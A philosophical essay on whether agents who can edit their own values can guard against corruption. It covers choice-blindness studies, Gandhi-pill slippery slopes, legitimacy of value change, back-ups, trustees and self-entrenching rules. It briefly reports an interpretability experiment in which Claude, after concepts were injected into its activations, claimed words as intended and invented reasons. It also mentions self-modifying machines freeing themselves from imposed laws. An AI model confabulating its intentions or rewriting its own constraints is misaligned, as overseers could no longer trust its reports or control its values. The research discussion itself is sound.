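Beth can't apply any of the historical tests to herself, because she doesn't know her own history. In Mele's story, she invents an explanation for her new enthusiasm and believes it. Experiments on choice blindness suggest that real people do something similar on a smaller scale.

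In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked 160 people to rate twelve moral statements on a nine-point scale from complete disagreement to complete agreement. Some participants rated general principles, and others rated statements about issues then in the news. When participants turned the page of the paper form, a hidden patch of glue pulled away two of the statements and exposed reversed versions underneath, while the ratings stayed as they were. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to do something now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. The researchers then asked participants to read out some of the statements, including the altered ones, and explain their answers.

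Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one of the two reversed statements as their own view, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original answer on at least one of them. These results need some caution because the trick altered the record of people's answers, not their minds, and some participants may have defended a statement because they had misread it or didn't want to contradict the form. Still, many participants gave sensible reasons for a view they had rejected a few minutes earlier.

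*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg et al., 2018) tested whether the substituted answers would last. In the first experiment, 140 people answered questions about political issues, and the researchers secretly changed some of the answers to the opposite side. One group only had to confirm the altered answers, while the other also had to explain them. Participants corrected about half of the changes. When they rated the same issues again, later in the session and a week afterwards, their attitudes had shifted towards the altered answers. The shift was considerably larger among those who had explained them. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same results. People with better analytical skills corrected more of the changes, but people who were more involved in politics did not.

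A week is a short time, and an opinion about a policy is a much smaller thing than Beth's ranking of values. But the difference between the groups matters for any check that relies on reflection, because a person who thinks up reasons for an attitude may believe she is testing it when she is helping it take hold. If someone has quietly strengthened Mara's craving, asking her to write an essay on why recognition matters to surgeons would be a bad way to find out whether she really endorses it.

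The Swedish researchers changed what people seemed to have said, whereas Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, changed the internal state behind an answer. His *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) reports experiments on Claude, the company's language model. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into one of Claude's replies and then asked whether Claude had meant to write it. Claude usually answered that the word was an accident. In other runs, he also inserted the pattern of internal activity that represents the word into Claude's processing of the text before the word appeared. Claude was then more likely to say it had meant to write the word, and it sometimes made up a reason for choosing it.

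Lindsey's explanation is that Claude judges what it intended partly from its earlier internal states, not only by rereading the text. If so, the check correctly distinguished a word that matched those states from one that didn't. But it could not distinguish a state that arose in the ordinary way from one that Lindsey had inserted. Mara would have the same difficulty after Edit C if she no longer remembered the edit.

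The experiment used single words in models that newer ones have since replaced, and the effects depended on where and how strongly Lindsey inserted the pattern. In a related test, he asked models whether they detected an inserted concept, and the best succeeded only about 20% of the time. He does not claim that Claude is conscious or that it introspects as people do.

### Endorsement that comes from training

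Claude is also an example of a system trained to endorse its own values. Anthropic trains it on a document that describes the character and values the company wants it to have, and published a version in January 2026 as Claude's constitution. In it, Anthropic acknowledges that this training shapes Claude's endorsement of the document, and so does not treat the endorsement as strong evidence that the document is right. The company adds that it wants to know where Claude disagrees. *On the incoherence of pure self-creation* records an exchange in which Claude, asked about an earlier version, said it could not tell whether its endorsement came from the training. The person talking to it replied, much as Frankfurt would, that nothing can control its own origin, so Claude's values could be its own as long as they were coherent, survived reflection and guided its behaviour in ways it would like.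 Claude agreed that this helped. The reply may be right about whose values they are, but it doesn't address whether Claude's endorsement is good evidence that the document is right. A model that had learned to endorse a badly mistaken document could also have coherent values that it approved of on reflection, and it might find the same reply just as reassuring.

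## Chains of edits, each endorsed when it is made

Mara would refuse Edit C if someone offered her all of it at once. But suppose they divided it into forty smaller edits, each of which made the craving slightly stronger and made her mind it slightly less. She might accept the first because it was so small. She would then mind the craving a little less, so the second would be easier to accept. All forty edits could have prior endorsement, and together they would have the same result as Edit C.

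Approval is not transitive, so a person can approve of each change in a series without approving of the end result. On Monday, Mara may approve of the person she will become on Tuesday, and on Tuesday she may approve of the person she will become on Wednesday, yet Monday's Mara may still be appalled by Wednesday's. The ties across time that Bratman relies on would not reveal the problem, because each step would follow naturally from the one before.

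### Desire surfing

A chain of edits can form without anyone planning it. Suber imagines a machine that wants A and revises its code to get it. As a side effect, the revision makes it want B instead. It revises its code again to get B, and that revision makes it want C. He calls this "desire surfing". He sees no reason why the series should ever end, or why it could not include desires that are harmful to the machine or to others, or abhorrent by the machine's earlier standards.

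Mara might start by wanting to sleep better after a bad day in theatre. She edits herself so that she remembers the day's operations less vividly at night. As a side effect, she becomes less curious about how her patients do after they go home. With her evenings free, she finds that she wants to write a textbook, so she sharpens her concentration. This makes her impatient with interruptions, which come mainly from patients. Soon she wants a post with no patients, though she never set out to care less about them.

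Better forecasts would help, since Mara might have refused the first edit if she had known its side effects. But a chain can go wrong even when the person knows exactly what every step will do to her.

### Gandhi and the pills

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes such a case in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012). Someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that will turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses because he is a pacifist and knows that people would die if he took it. He is then offered another $1 million to take a pill that would reduce his reluctance to murder by only 1%. He accepts, because he would still be very unlikely to kill anyone and could save lives by giving the money to charity. He can repeat the deal as often as he likes.

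Alexander supposes that the original Gandhi, thinking soberly, would stop after five pills, because he can't be sure of keeping to his ideals with less than 95% of his pacifism. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill has only 95% of the original reluctance, so he cares a little less about pacifism and thinks that 90% would be no disaster. If each Gandhi will accept a successor up to 5% more murderous than himself, but no more, they will keep taking pills until one of them is killing people in the streets of Delhi. If each pill removes 1% of the original reluctance, that takes at most a hundred pills and earns him up to $100 million.

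Alexander finds the obvious solution, refusing the first pill, odd too, because Gandhi would be turning down a million dollars to avoid becoming someone who would behave almost exactly as he does now. He suggests that Gandhi pick a limit in advance and bind himself to it. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls this limit a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people settle on a conspicuous point when nothing else distinguishes it from its neighbours.

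If it forecast well enough, the realistic agent that Everitt and colleagues describe would refuse a first pill that it expected to lead to a hundredth. If it could make sure that the fifth was the last, it could take five. The limit therefore lets Gandhi collect $5 million that he would otherwise have to decline.

### Forty small edits

The same thing can happen to Mara. The numbers in her example are easier to follow, but they are invented and assume that her concern for strangers can be measured on a single scale. Most of her patients are strangers, and worrying about them keeps her awake. Each edit improves her sleep a little and cuts her remaining concern by 5%. She accepts any single cut of less than 6% of the concern she has at the time.

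After *n* edits, the concern that remains is 0.95ⁿ of the original.

| Edits made | Concern left | Loss from the latest edit | Loss from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 90% | 5% | 10% |
| 4 | 81% | 5% | 19% |
| 5 | 77% | 5% | 23% |
| 10 | 60% | 5% | 40% |
| 20 | 36% | 5% | 64% |
| 40 | 13% | 5% | 87% |

Every edit passes Mara's test, because the loss she looks at is always 5%. She would have refused the first two as a single edit, since together they remove nearly 10%. An editor could get her approval for a large change by splitting it into small enough edits.

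Now suppose that the original Mara could judge the running total. She dislikes sudden changes, so she limits any single cut to 6%, but she accepts that a long career may harden her somewhat and would tolerate a total loss of 20%. The first four edits bring the loss to 18.5%, which she accepts. The fifth would bring it to 22.6%, so she rejects it.

The slide depends on Mara judging each edit against the concern she has left. If each edit instead removed 5% of her original concern, the fifth would take 5 of the remaining 80 points, or 6.25%, and she would refuse it without any help from her earlier self. Fixed-size edits would not protect Gandhi, because each version of him is willing to lose another five points however few remain.

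A chain can go wrong even if the person's standards never change. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who wears a device that causes pain, with settings from 0 to 1,000. He gets $10,000 each time he turns it up by one, and he can never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so he always prefers the higher one and the money. At 1,000 he is in so much pain that he would give back all $10 million to be rid of it, though his dislike of pain and liking for money have stayed the same throughout. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* says that someone has a dynamic choice problem when a series of choices serves her concerns badly although each choice seems well suited to serving them.

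Philosophers disagree about whether Quinn's man makes a mistake. Quinn thought the man should choose a reasonable stopping point and stick to it. This is hard to justify on the usual view of practical rationality, because when he reaches that point he can still go one step further and would prefer to. *Intransitive Preferences, Vagueness, and the Structure of Procrastination* (2010) argues, against Quinn, that it isn't irrational to have such preferences or to choose from them. If that is right, Mara may end up with 13% of her concern without having reasoned badly at any step, so she can't count on good reasoning to prevent this and needs a rule about the whole chain.

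### Rules for stopping a chain

She can use four kinds of rule, one of which has two versions. The rules give these results when someone offers her the forty edits.

| Rule | Edits she makes | Concern left |
|---|---|---|
| Her current self must approve | 40 | 13% |
| Her original self may veto, and tolerates a 20% loss | 4 | 81% |
| Total change may not exceed 20% | 4 | 81% |
| Total change may not exceed 20% in any one year | 4 a year | 13% after ten years |
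| She stops after three edits, a number fixed in advance | 3 | 86% |

Approval by the current self takes no effort to check, and it lets Mara act on everything she has learned so far. But it puts no limit on where she ends up.

**A veto for the original self** stops the gradual drift and, unlike a numerical limit, lets her judge each edit by its purpose. The original Mara might refuse a tiny edit that made her enjoy patients' fear and allow a large one that cured her of a phobia. But she would judge by what she knew on the first day, so she could hold the later Mara to mistakes she would otherwise have outgrown, much as an assistant that served only Bob's first preferences could keep him a conspiracy theorist. Someone would also have to keep the original Mara available, perhaps as a stored copy.

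A less strict version would give the veto to the Mara who would have existed by now without any edits. She would still have aged, read and operated, so the standard would change over time. Carroll and colleagues consider a rule of this kind for AI assistants and object that it gives up on helping people develop better than they would have on their own. They also find that it can still permit bad influence, since the person's unaided preferences may favour it. Derek, who longs to be a poet and will hate being one, would become a poet under this rule too.

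A cap on total change requires a record of the original Mara, but nobody has to consult her. The cap applies in both directions, so it would stop her from becoming 30% more concerned about strangers as well as 30% less. Its effect also depends on the starting point. If Mara reset that point every January, she could make four edits a year and reach the same forty edits in ten years, so the cap would only slow the slide.

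Whatever the cap measures, it will miss something. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has described how people who adopt a metric for something they value tend to stop noticing whatever the metric leaves out, as students may lose sight of curiosity once they are graded. Mara might keep her score for concern above 80% and fail to notice that she had stopped asking patients' families how they were. Capping each attitude separately can also fail. Suppose that whether she admits an error to a patient's family depends on the product of her concern, honesty and courage. Four edits to each would leave all three at 81%, within their caps, but the product would fall to about 54%.

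Alexander describes a political version of this last problem. In his imaginary country, 49% of the people are atheists who hate religion, and 51 religions have 1% each. A Zoroastrian who dislikes Taoists accepts a ban on them, then bans on Sikhs and Jains. The atheists now outnumber the remaining religious people, who can't stop them from banning Zoroastrians. Mara's attitudes may protect one another in the same way. If her managers want her to discharge patients too early, she may refuse partly out of concern and partly out of stubbornness and professional vanity. She could remove the stubbornness and vanity with a clear conscience, then find that her concern alone was too weak to make her refuse.

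**A fixed stopping point** is the simplest rule to check, because it only requires counting the edits. But a limit of three is arbitrary, since nothing about the fourth edit makes it worse than the third, and Mara will want to make it when she gets there. In Alexander's example, Gandhi is eager to set a new limit at 90% once he has taken five pills.

He uses an example without pills to suggest why she might hold to the limit anyway. He is playing a computer game and has decided to stop at midnight. At midnight, ten more minutes always looks better than stopping. But if he breaks the one limit he believed in, he has no reason to expect that he will respect the next one. He realizes that he is choosing between stopping now and probably playing all night, so he turns the computer off.

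This reasoning works only for someone who still dreads where the edits lead. After three edits Mara has 86% of her concern and would be horrified to end up with 13%, so she can refuse a fourth edit on the grounds that it would probably lead to a fortieth. After twenty edits, the prospect of ending up with 13% would frighten her much less. A limit is therefore more likely to hold if she sets it early. The outside guarantees that Gandhi uses can also fail in a mind that can edit itself. His friend's threat works because he values his possessions, and his oath works because he minds breaking his word. Mara could edit away either attitude, and a rule that covered only her concern for strangers would not forbid it.

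### Moral growth has the same form

Suppose a man grows up despising foreigners. He moves to a port city, and each foreigner he gets to know reduces his contempt by 5%. After forty acquaintances he has 13% of it left. His younger self would have been disgusted by what he has become. If that younger self could have vetoed any total change above 20%, the process would have stopped after four acquaintances, with 81% of his contempt intact. The arithmetic is the same as Mara's. Any rule that stops her from hardening, if it is based only on the size of the change or on what the original self would accept, also stops him from getting better.

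Suber is willing to tolerate desire surfing, in which a machine pursues A until B seems better, then pursues B until C seems better. He points out that many sane and worthy adults have become, over ten or twenty years, something their younger selves would have deplored. They are happy about it, and they conclude that the young don't understand what is worth wanting. If the machine consented at each step, he thinks much of the basis for condemning the outcome is gone. Stopping a consensual series for the machine's own good would let its earlier competent decisions constrain its later ones, and he thinks we would do that only if we wanted to "put a brake on development".

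He makes an exception when the new desires harm people who haven't consented. Other people may then step in, just as they may stop anyone from hurting somebody else, and he doesn't count this as paternalism. Mara's forty edits probably fall under the exception, because the strangers she would stop caring about include the people she operates on. Her earlier self would have hated the result, but that alone wouldn't be enough for the exception to apply.

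Suber's argument is about when other people may interfere, so Mara can accept all of it and still have to decide whether to begin. Her friends may have no right to stop her after the fourth edit, but she can reasonably refuse the first because she can see where the rest lead. She can also restrict her later self. Suber calls this self-paternalism. His examples include signing a contract, setting up an irrevocable trust and pouring away all the alcohol in the house. He doesn't settle when it is justified, though he mentions the person's competence and the possibility that we may do to ourselves what we may not do to others. An adult who pours away the whisky has a good case, while a twenty-year-old who arranged for somebody to punish him if he ever stopped despising foreigners would have a poor one, even though the two arrangements work in the same way.

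### Judging the process that changed the values

If neither the size of a change nor the earlier self's opinion of it separates growth from corruption, perhaps the way it came about does. *Premise one* (Ammann, 2023) argues that human values are malleable. Its companion paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, adds that some value changes are legitimate and others are not. Because AI systems can increasingly affect how people's values develop, it argues that they should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

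Ammann takes the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where people use it to assess how a government came to power and how it operates. Applied to a change in values, it concerns how the change happened. It leaves open whether the result is good, and the answer may depend on whether one judges by the old values or the new ones.

Three people who come to love jazz illustrate the idea. Daniel dozes through a concert a friend takes him to, but suspects he is missing something. He listens carefully for weeks, struggles at first, and gradually comes to love the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love it. Finley has no view about jazz until a video site starts recommending a lot of it, and is obsessed a few weeks later. Ammann expects most people to accept Daniel's change and object to Elsa's, although both end up with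 the same harmless taste. Finley's case falls somewhere in between.

Ammann proposes two criteria to explain these reactions: how far the person determined the process herself, and how far she could still correct its course by slowing, stopping or redirecting it. Ammann offers them as a starting point for a fuller account. Daniel scores well on both, since he chose to listen and could have given up on any evening. Elsa may have gone freely to her first meeting, but the cult then worked on her in ways that left her little control.

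The criteria give sensible results for single edits. If a stranger makes Edit C while Mara sleeps, she has determined nothing and had no chance to stop it. If she makes Edit A herself, she has chosen to delete her craving. Unlike Daniel, she can't stop halfway through, but she keeps the attitudes she would need to recognize a mistake, and she could put the craving back.

The forty edits are harder to judge. Mara never decided to lose 87% of her concern, but she did choose each of the 5% cuts that produced that loss. In that respect she seems to have determined the process even more fully than Daniel did. Daniel's inkling about jazz was what Ammann, borrowing from the philosopher Agnes Callard, calls a proleptic reason, a reason based on a value that a person can so far only partly grasp. Mara had no inkling that there was anything good about indifference to strangers. Requiring a proleptic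 reason would rule out her chain of edits, but it would also rule out the change in the man in the port city, who was looking for work and had no idea that he was about to lose his prejudices.

Whether Mara was able to correct her course depends on what "able" means. She could have stopped after any edit or reversed the earlier ones, and lost only the wish to do so. If being able means that nothing would have prevented her, her chain of edits passes. If it requires that she still care enough to notice a problem, she fails by the later edits, but Daniel may fail too, since he has lost the boredom that would once have made him give up.

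Neither criterion captures one difference between them. Daniel's change depended on what jazz was like. If the music had been as dull as he first thought, weeks of careful listening would probably have left him bored. Likewise, the man in the port city would have kept his contempt if the foreigners he met had all robbed him. Mara's edits would have reduced her concern for strangers by the same amount whatever strangers were like. This explains what is wrong with her chain without ruling out gradual change, but it applies equally to Edit A. Edit A is at least supported by the thinking she did beforehand, whereas by the thirtieth edit to her concern she is relying on a judgement that the previous twenty-nine helped to form.

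A rule based on process will also reject some changes that everyone would welcome. An addict might want to make herself sober for a year, with no way to undo the change during that year, because she knows she would undo it on the first bad night. She would approve before and after, but the rule would reject the change because she would have given up the power to change course. Ammann accepts this kind of drawback. On this view, it would be illegitimate to press a button that turned everyone in the world against war, unless people had some way to back out. Ammann thinks that dropping this requirement would risk much worse. Ammann also thinks it is wrong to obstruct legitimate change, citing John Stuart Mill's observation that people have often been mistaken about what is right, which is a reason to leave them room to change their minds.

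Mara could make her own chain more like Daniel's education by waiting several months between edits and spending them with patients. If an edit had made her careless, she might see a patient suffer because of it and undo the edit. Waiting would help most after the early edits, while she still cared enough to be troubled by a patient's suffering.

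## Ways to keep a judge that the edit has not changed

Waiting between edits helps Mara only while she can still tell that something has gone wrong. After Edit C she would be content with her craving, so she could wait for years and see nothing to undo. She would do better to arrange beforehand for a judge that the edit can't change, such as an earlier version of herself, another person or a rule.

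### A back-up with instructions

Before an edit, Mara could store a complete copy of herself and leave instructions about when to restore it, which Suber calls a "living will". The copy stays fixed because nobody runs it. A friend holds it and decides whether her conditions for restoring it have been met. Suber thinks restoring a machine is clearly permissible if it consented beforehand and described a botched edit precisely enough that the restoration carries out its own will and not other people's.

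Such descriptions are hard to write. If Mara writes "Restore me if I become a worse surgeon", her friend has to decide what a good surgeon is. A more specific instruction, such as "Restore me if I keep more than two cases a year that the head of department would have given to someone else", leaves him little to decide, but it would miss the change if she shared out her cases fairly and stopped visiting patients after surgery.

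The restored Mara would also remember nothing that had happened since she made the copy. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes taking sleeping pills that erased his memory of the half-hour before he fell asleep. If he made a decision in that half-hour, he had to write to himself as he would to another person, and he once found a letter under his razor that he couldn't remember writing. The edited Mara could also leave a letter, if she wanted to help the restored Mara who was about to replace her.

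She probably wouldn't want to. Suber thinks restoring a back-up is easiest to justify when an edit has left a machine incompetent, because the machine can then choose again, much as people sober up a friend before he marries or joins the army. To judge competence, he asks whether the person knew the relevant facts, appreciated the risks, gave them proper weight and had an unclouded mind. After Edit C, Mara could know the facts, appreciate the risks and think clearly. Her friend could object only that she gave recognition too much weight, which is what the earlier and later Mara disagree about. If he restored the copy, he would override a competent and contented woman. Suber finds it a "nice question" whether this would count as paternalism when the machine had authorised it, since the restoration follows its earlier will and opposes its present one.

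Mara also has to decide whether to let herself cancel the instructions later. If she does, she will cancel them as soon as Edit C takes effect. Otherwise, she will have to live under the orders of someone she no longer agrees with.

### Trying the edit on a copy

Mara could instead edit a copy of herself and watch what happens. The original Mara, unchanged, would then decide what to do. According to Suber, she could delete the copy if she thinks the edit was a mistake, delete herself if even she thinks the copy is better, keep both, or delete the copy and make the same edit to herself.

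Mara could make Edit A on a copy of herself and see whether the copy still practised difficult techniques when nobody was going to admire them, which no forecast could show her. But she shouldn't rely on the copy's opinion of the edit, because a copy with Edit C would warmly recommend Edit C. She would learn more by asking a colleague to review the copy's decisions about patients without telling him whether she or the copy had made them.

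But the copy is a person with Mara's memories and her fear of death. Suber says we might conclude that changing a copy and then destroying it was "justified but for the murder involved". Keeping every copy would avoid the killing, but each trial would add another surgeon who believed that Mara's job and friends were hers.

### Time limits and delays

An edit could also have a time limit, which Suber suggests a machine might use so that any injury from a change would be undone on a set date. The software would record the old strengths of the desires and attitudes that the edit altered and restore them on that date. Mara would decide on this reversal when she set the limit. Unlike a restored back-up, she would remember the trial, so she could judge the edit by her old attitudes while knowing what living with it was like.

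Suber points out that a machine may do permanent harm to others during a trial, as Mara might to her patients, and he suggests that it experiment only when it has no important work or can't hurt anyone. If Mara took leave from operating, her patients would be safe, but she would learn little about how Edit C affected her choice of cases. The edited Mara must also be unable to remove the limit on the trial, because she would want to keep her contentment.

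A delay before the edit keeps the unedited Mara as the judge. It works like stopping a man about to walk onto an unsafe bridge. Most people Suber has asked would stop him long enough to explain the danger, then let him cross if he still wanted to.

In the earlier illustration, Mara asked for Edit A on 30% of days and for Edit B on 7%, and Edit A came first about 81% of the time. Suppose the software now questions her on three days spread across each month, and makes an edit only if she asks for the same one every time. The chance in any month is:

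- 0.30³ = 0.027 for Edit A;
- 0.07³ ≈ 0.0003 for Edit B.

Edit A would now come first about 99% of the time, and she would wait about three years on average before either went ahead.

The delay makes Edit A more likely because she asks for it more often, not because it is better. If she asked for Edit B on 35% of days and Edit A on 30%, the delay would raise the chance of Edit B from 54% to 61%. A delay can keep her from acting on a rare mood, but it doesn't protect her from a mistaken preference that persists.

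### Earlier selves and trustees

To guard against settled mistakes, Mara could consult versions of herself from different dates. Suppose she stores a copy before each edit, and the software wakes the five most recent copies and follows the majority. This might work well against a sudden change such as Edit C, because each copy keeps the attitudes she had on its date and most of them would refuse it.

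The panel would work badly against the forty small edits that each removed 5% of Mara's remaining concern for strangers. If every copy tolerates a loss of up to 20% from its own level of concern, then when Mara proposes the next edit, the five copies see losses of about 5%, 10%, 14%, 19% and 23%. Four approve and one objects. A new copy then replaces the oldest one, so the next vote goes the same way, and the panel would approve all forty edits. To stop the slide, it would have to include the original Mara permanently and give her a veto.

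Copies of one person also tend to share her faults. Huckleberry Finn at eleven, twelve and thirteen would probably have voted unanimously to delete his sympathy for the runaway slave Jim. And a mind that can copy itself can create extra voters, so the software would have to count only one vote from each date.

An edit to Mara doesn't alter an outside trustee's brain. She might give a retired colleague the only key to the editing tool and ask him to refuse any edit that she would have rejected on the day she gave it to him. He could also compare her behaviour with her old records, which matters because people often don't notice when someone has altered their attitudes, and may invent reasons for the new ones. But he could misjudge her, die, take a bribe or change his mind about ambition. If he uses his own judgement instead of following her instructions, he becomes the guardian that the endorsement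 check was supposed to make unnecessary.

These procedures catch different errors. The table compares how each would handle two ways Mara could reach the state that Edit C produces, assuming the software enforces the procedure.

| Procedure | Mara asks for Edit C on a vain evening | A mistake in Edit A has the effect of Edit C |
|---|---|---|
| Back-up with instructions | The friend restores her later | The friend restores her later |
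| Trial on a copy | Goes ahead, if she is still vain when she judges the copy | She finds the mistake in the copy |
| Time limit | Lapses on the set date | Lapses, unless the mistake also removed the limit |
| Delay | She withdraws the request once the mood passes | Goes ahead |
| Vote of earlier copies | Most of them refuse | Goes ahead |
| Trustee | He refuses | Goes ahead, unless he checks the result |

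A delay followed by a trial on a copy would deal with both cases, if Mara could bring herself to make the copy.

### A rule that protects itself

These procedures all fail if Mara can change the software first. She might prefer to protect her judgement directly, with a rule that forbids any edit to her endorsing attitudes. The rule would allow Edit A, which changes only a first-order desire, and block Edits B and C. Her attitudes could then change only through thinking or experience, and nobody would have to decide case by case.

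If the rule doesn't cover itself, an editor can delete it and then make Edit C. The same problem arises in constitutions that forbid amending certain provisions. *A Fossilised Constitution?* (2004) discusses the theory of "double amendment", in which legislators first remove the prohibition and then change the provision. The obvious fix is to make the rule protect itself too. Suber gives an example in *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself*: "Neither rule R nor this sentence shall be amended."

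An absolute ban might turn out to be a mistake, so Mara could choose a rule that permits changes by a strict procedure. This raises an old puzzle about whether a rule can authorise a change to itself. Suppose she uses her rule to replace it with a laxer one:

1. A change to her endorsing attitudes, or to this rule, is valid only if she approves it on three separate days.
2. On three separate days, she approves a new rule that requires approval on only one day.
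3. So a change to her endorsing attitudes, or to the rule, is valid if she approves it on one day.

A change she has approved on only one day is invalid by the first line and valid by the third. The Danish jurist and logician Alf Ross argued in 1969 that such an inference must fail, because nobody can validly derive a conclusion that contradicts a premise it depends on. According to Clark's *Self-Amendment Paradox*, Ross also thought that a rule which refers wholly to itself has no meaning, and that one which refers only partly to itself is no better off.

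Ross wasn't satisfied by the natural reply that the old rule applies until the change and the new one afterwards. Suber (1990) explains why in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*. The reply keeps the two rules from being in force at the same time, but the new rule still contradicts the one it gets its authority from. Ross's solution was an unwritten higher rule that authorises the change. Mara's version might be "follow whichever rule the last one put in its place". But nothing could change that higher rule, since no rule stands above it and Ross held that it couldn't change itself.

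Suber accepts that self-amendment is contradictory but argues that it can still be lawful. Forty-seven of the fifty American states have done it. In his view, law gets its authority from being accepted by the people and officials who live under it, and they may accept a change that a logician would reject. For the same reason, no rule can make itself permanent. A rule that forbids its own repeal may happen to last forever, but a later generation can repeal it if enough people accept the repeal.

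The puzzle applies to people as well as constitutions. In *Paradox of Self-Amendment*, Suber reads John Stuart Mill's remark that it isn't freedom to be allowed to give up one's freedom as a claim about what kind of power freedom is. A continuing power can do anything except limit itself permanently. A self-embracing power can do that too, but only once, since afterwards it lacks whatever it gave up. British lawyers have argued over whether the House of Lords could vote to abolish itself irrevocably, and the answer depends partly on which kind of power it has. Whether Mara can permanently bind her later self likewise depends on which kind of authority she has over herself.

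A rule that is only Mara's own commitment lasts as long as she accepts it, and whether she accepts it depends on the attitudes it was meant to protect. A statute can't physically stop anyone from voting to repeal it, but a program can block changes to part of Mara's data whatever she thinks about it. Suber makes a similar point about Isaac Asimov's laws for fictional robots. A machine that can revise its own code could free itself from such laws unless they also blocked their own repeal, in which case it never had full freedom to modify itself. Whoever controls the computer that Mara runs on could still get past such a lock, so a lock that Mara could never open would give that person the final say over her mind.

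Two protections combined can be weaker than they look. Suppose the trustee can waive the delay, and Mara can replace the trustee after a delay. A contented Mara could wait a month and appoint an admirer, who would waive every delay she asked him to. Suber calls this manoeuvre the see-saw method, because someone uses each of two amending procedures in turn to change the other.

### The Russian and his wife

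Even if a lock worked perfectly, we could still ask what right the earlier Mara had to impose it. Parfit imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should regard him as having ceased to exist, leaving only a "corrupted later self". In middle age he asks her to revoke the document.

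Parfit thinks a person of sound mind can normally release someone from a promise made to him, even if the promise rules this out. If a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and ignore any later order to the contrary, and then tells them to retreat, they should retreat. An addict who made you promise to withhold cigarettes is different, because addiction clouds his judgement when he begs for one. The Russian's judgement is clear, so his wife can think he is unable to release her only if she made the promise, in some sense, to someone else. Parfit finds that understandable. She loves the young man she married, and she may believe that he no longer exists, even though her husband is still the same human being.

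On this view, Mara's trustee could refuse to release the lock only if Edit C had in some sense replaced her. That is hard to believe, because the edit leaves her memories, skills and nearly all her desires intact. She might declare beforehand that her wish to put patients first was essential to her, as the Russian did with his ideals. Parfit allows this, since there is no fixed criterion for when a new self begins, but he warns that people may say such things insincerely. For example, a man who robbed a bank this morning can't escape blame by saying that his past self did it.

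Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, argues that the story undermines itself. Parfit grants some force to the objection that a person can commit only his present self. If the middle-aged landowner is a different self, the young man signed away somebody else's land. Beck adds that the wife will also have changed over twenty years, so her own promise may no longer bind her. And if her husband's change of ideals amounts to his death, she is his widow and can no longer give the consent that the document requires from his wife. On a less drastic reading, the landowner keeps many of his younger self's memories and projects, and with them some right to release her.

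Beck's objection creates a dilemma for Mara's lock. If the woman after Edit C is still Mara, she can cancel the arrangement. If she is someone else, the earlier Mara had no right to make decisions about her mind.

Suber's example of two machines makes the conflict plainer, because both parties are present. Hal 1.0 makes an experimental, modified copy of itself, Hal 1.1. Each wants to erase the other, and each would be forcing "Hal" to be a version that it would rather not be. Neither has an obvious claim to speak for Hal. The original came first, but that alone doesn't entitle it to kill. Suber thinks questions about murder take priority here over questions about paternalism. Questions about murder also arise for a back-up, since overwriting the edited Mara with her stored copy ends the life she has been living.

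The earlier Mara has a better claim when she asks for less, such as a time limit on the edit. She chose the limit along with the edit, and when the edit expires she is still alive, remembers the year and can argue about whether to repeat it. Letting the desire expire is closer to ending a prescription than to erasing a person. Her patients have a separate claim, whichever Mara has authority. If she chooses cases badly, the hospital can take that choice away from her without changing her craving or her contentment.

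### Protecting a mistake

An effective guard against self-modification preserves an agent's bad values as well as its good ones. For example, Article V of the United States Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 to the clause that kept Congress from banning the import of slaves. Congress's ban took effect as soon as that protection lapsed.

Suber takes some comfort from the weakness of such guards. Because no law is immutable, people can't blame their ancestors for an unjust law that they go on accepting. Digital storage could remove that comfort. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that it would make institutions far more stable than any so far. People could record complex values digitally, use error correction to keep the record exact and store copies in many places, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action would be likely to interrupt the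 storage. William MacAskill raised a similar concern about self-modification in 2025. He argued that people who could choose their beliefs and preferences precisely could also control the values of their future selves. One of his examples is a religious zealot who makes his faith unshakeable.

A mind's values are easy to preserve if they sit in a separate file, since the mind can learn while the file stays the same. But Mara's concern for patients is bound up with her memories, her skills and what she notices on a ward. To keep it exactly as it is, she would have to stop learning, or else consult a stored copy of herself that would know less and less about the cases put to it. If patients fifty years later chose their own surgeons from published results, the stored Mara might object to a colleague's interest in her own reputation without realising that patients now relied on it.

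How much a safeguard fixes Mara's views in place depends on which changes it guards against. A panel of her old copies with a veto, or a friend who restores a back-up whenever her views have changed too far, would undo what she had learned as readily as what someone had installed. The rule against editing her endorsing attitudes is less restrictive, because it still lets persuasion and experience change them. Under that rule, a Huckleberry Finn who could edit himself could still give up his belief in slavery after months on a raft with Jim.

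But the rule would also let him delete his sympathy for Jim, which is a first-order feeling and his best reason to doubt the belief. Mara could fix this by protecting every feeling that might one day change her mind. Her craving might be one of them, since it may be what keeps her practising, and the rule would then forbid Edit A, the one edit she had good reason to make.

She could set the guard to expire every ten years, when she would be free to keep, loosen or drop it. That would limit the damage if she had protected a mistake. But if Edit C had somehow got past it, the contented Mara could wait for the next expiry date and then loosen or drop the guard.
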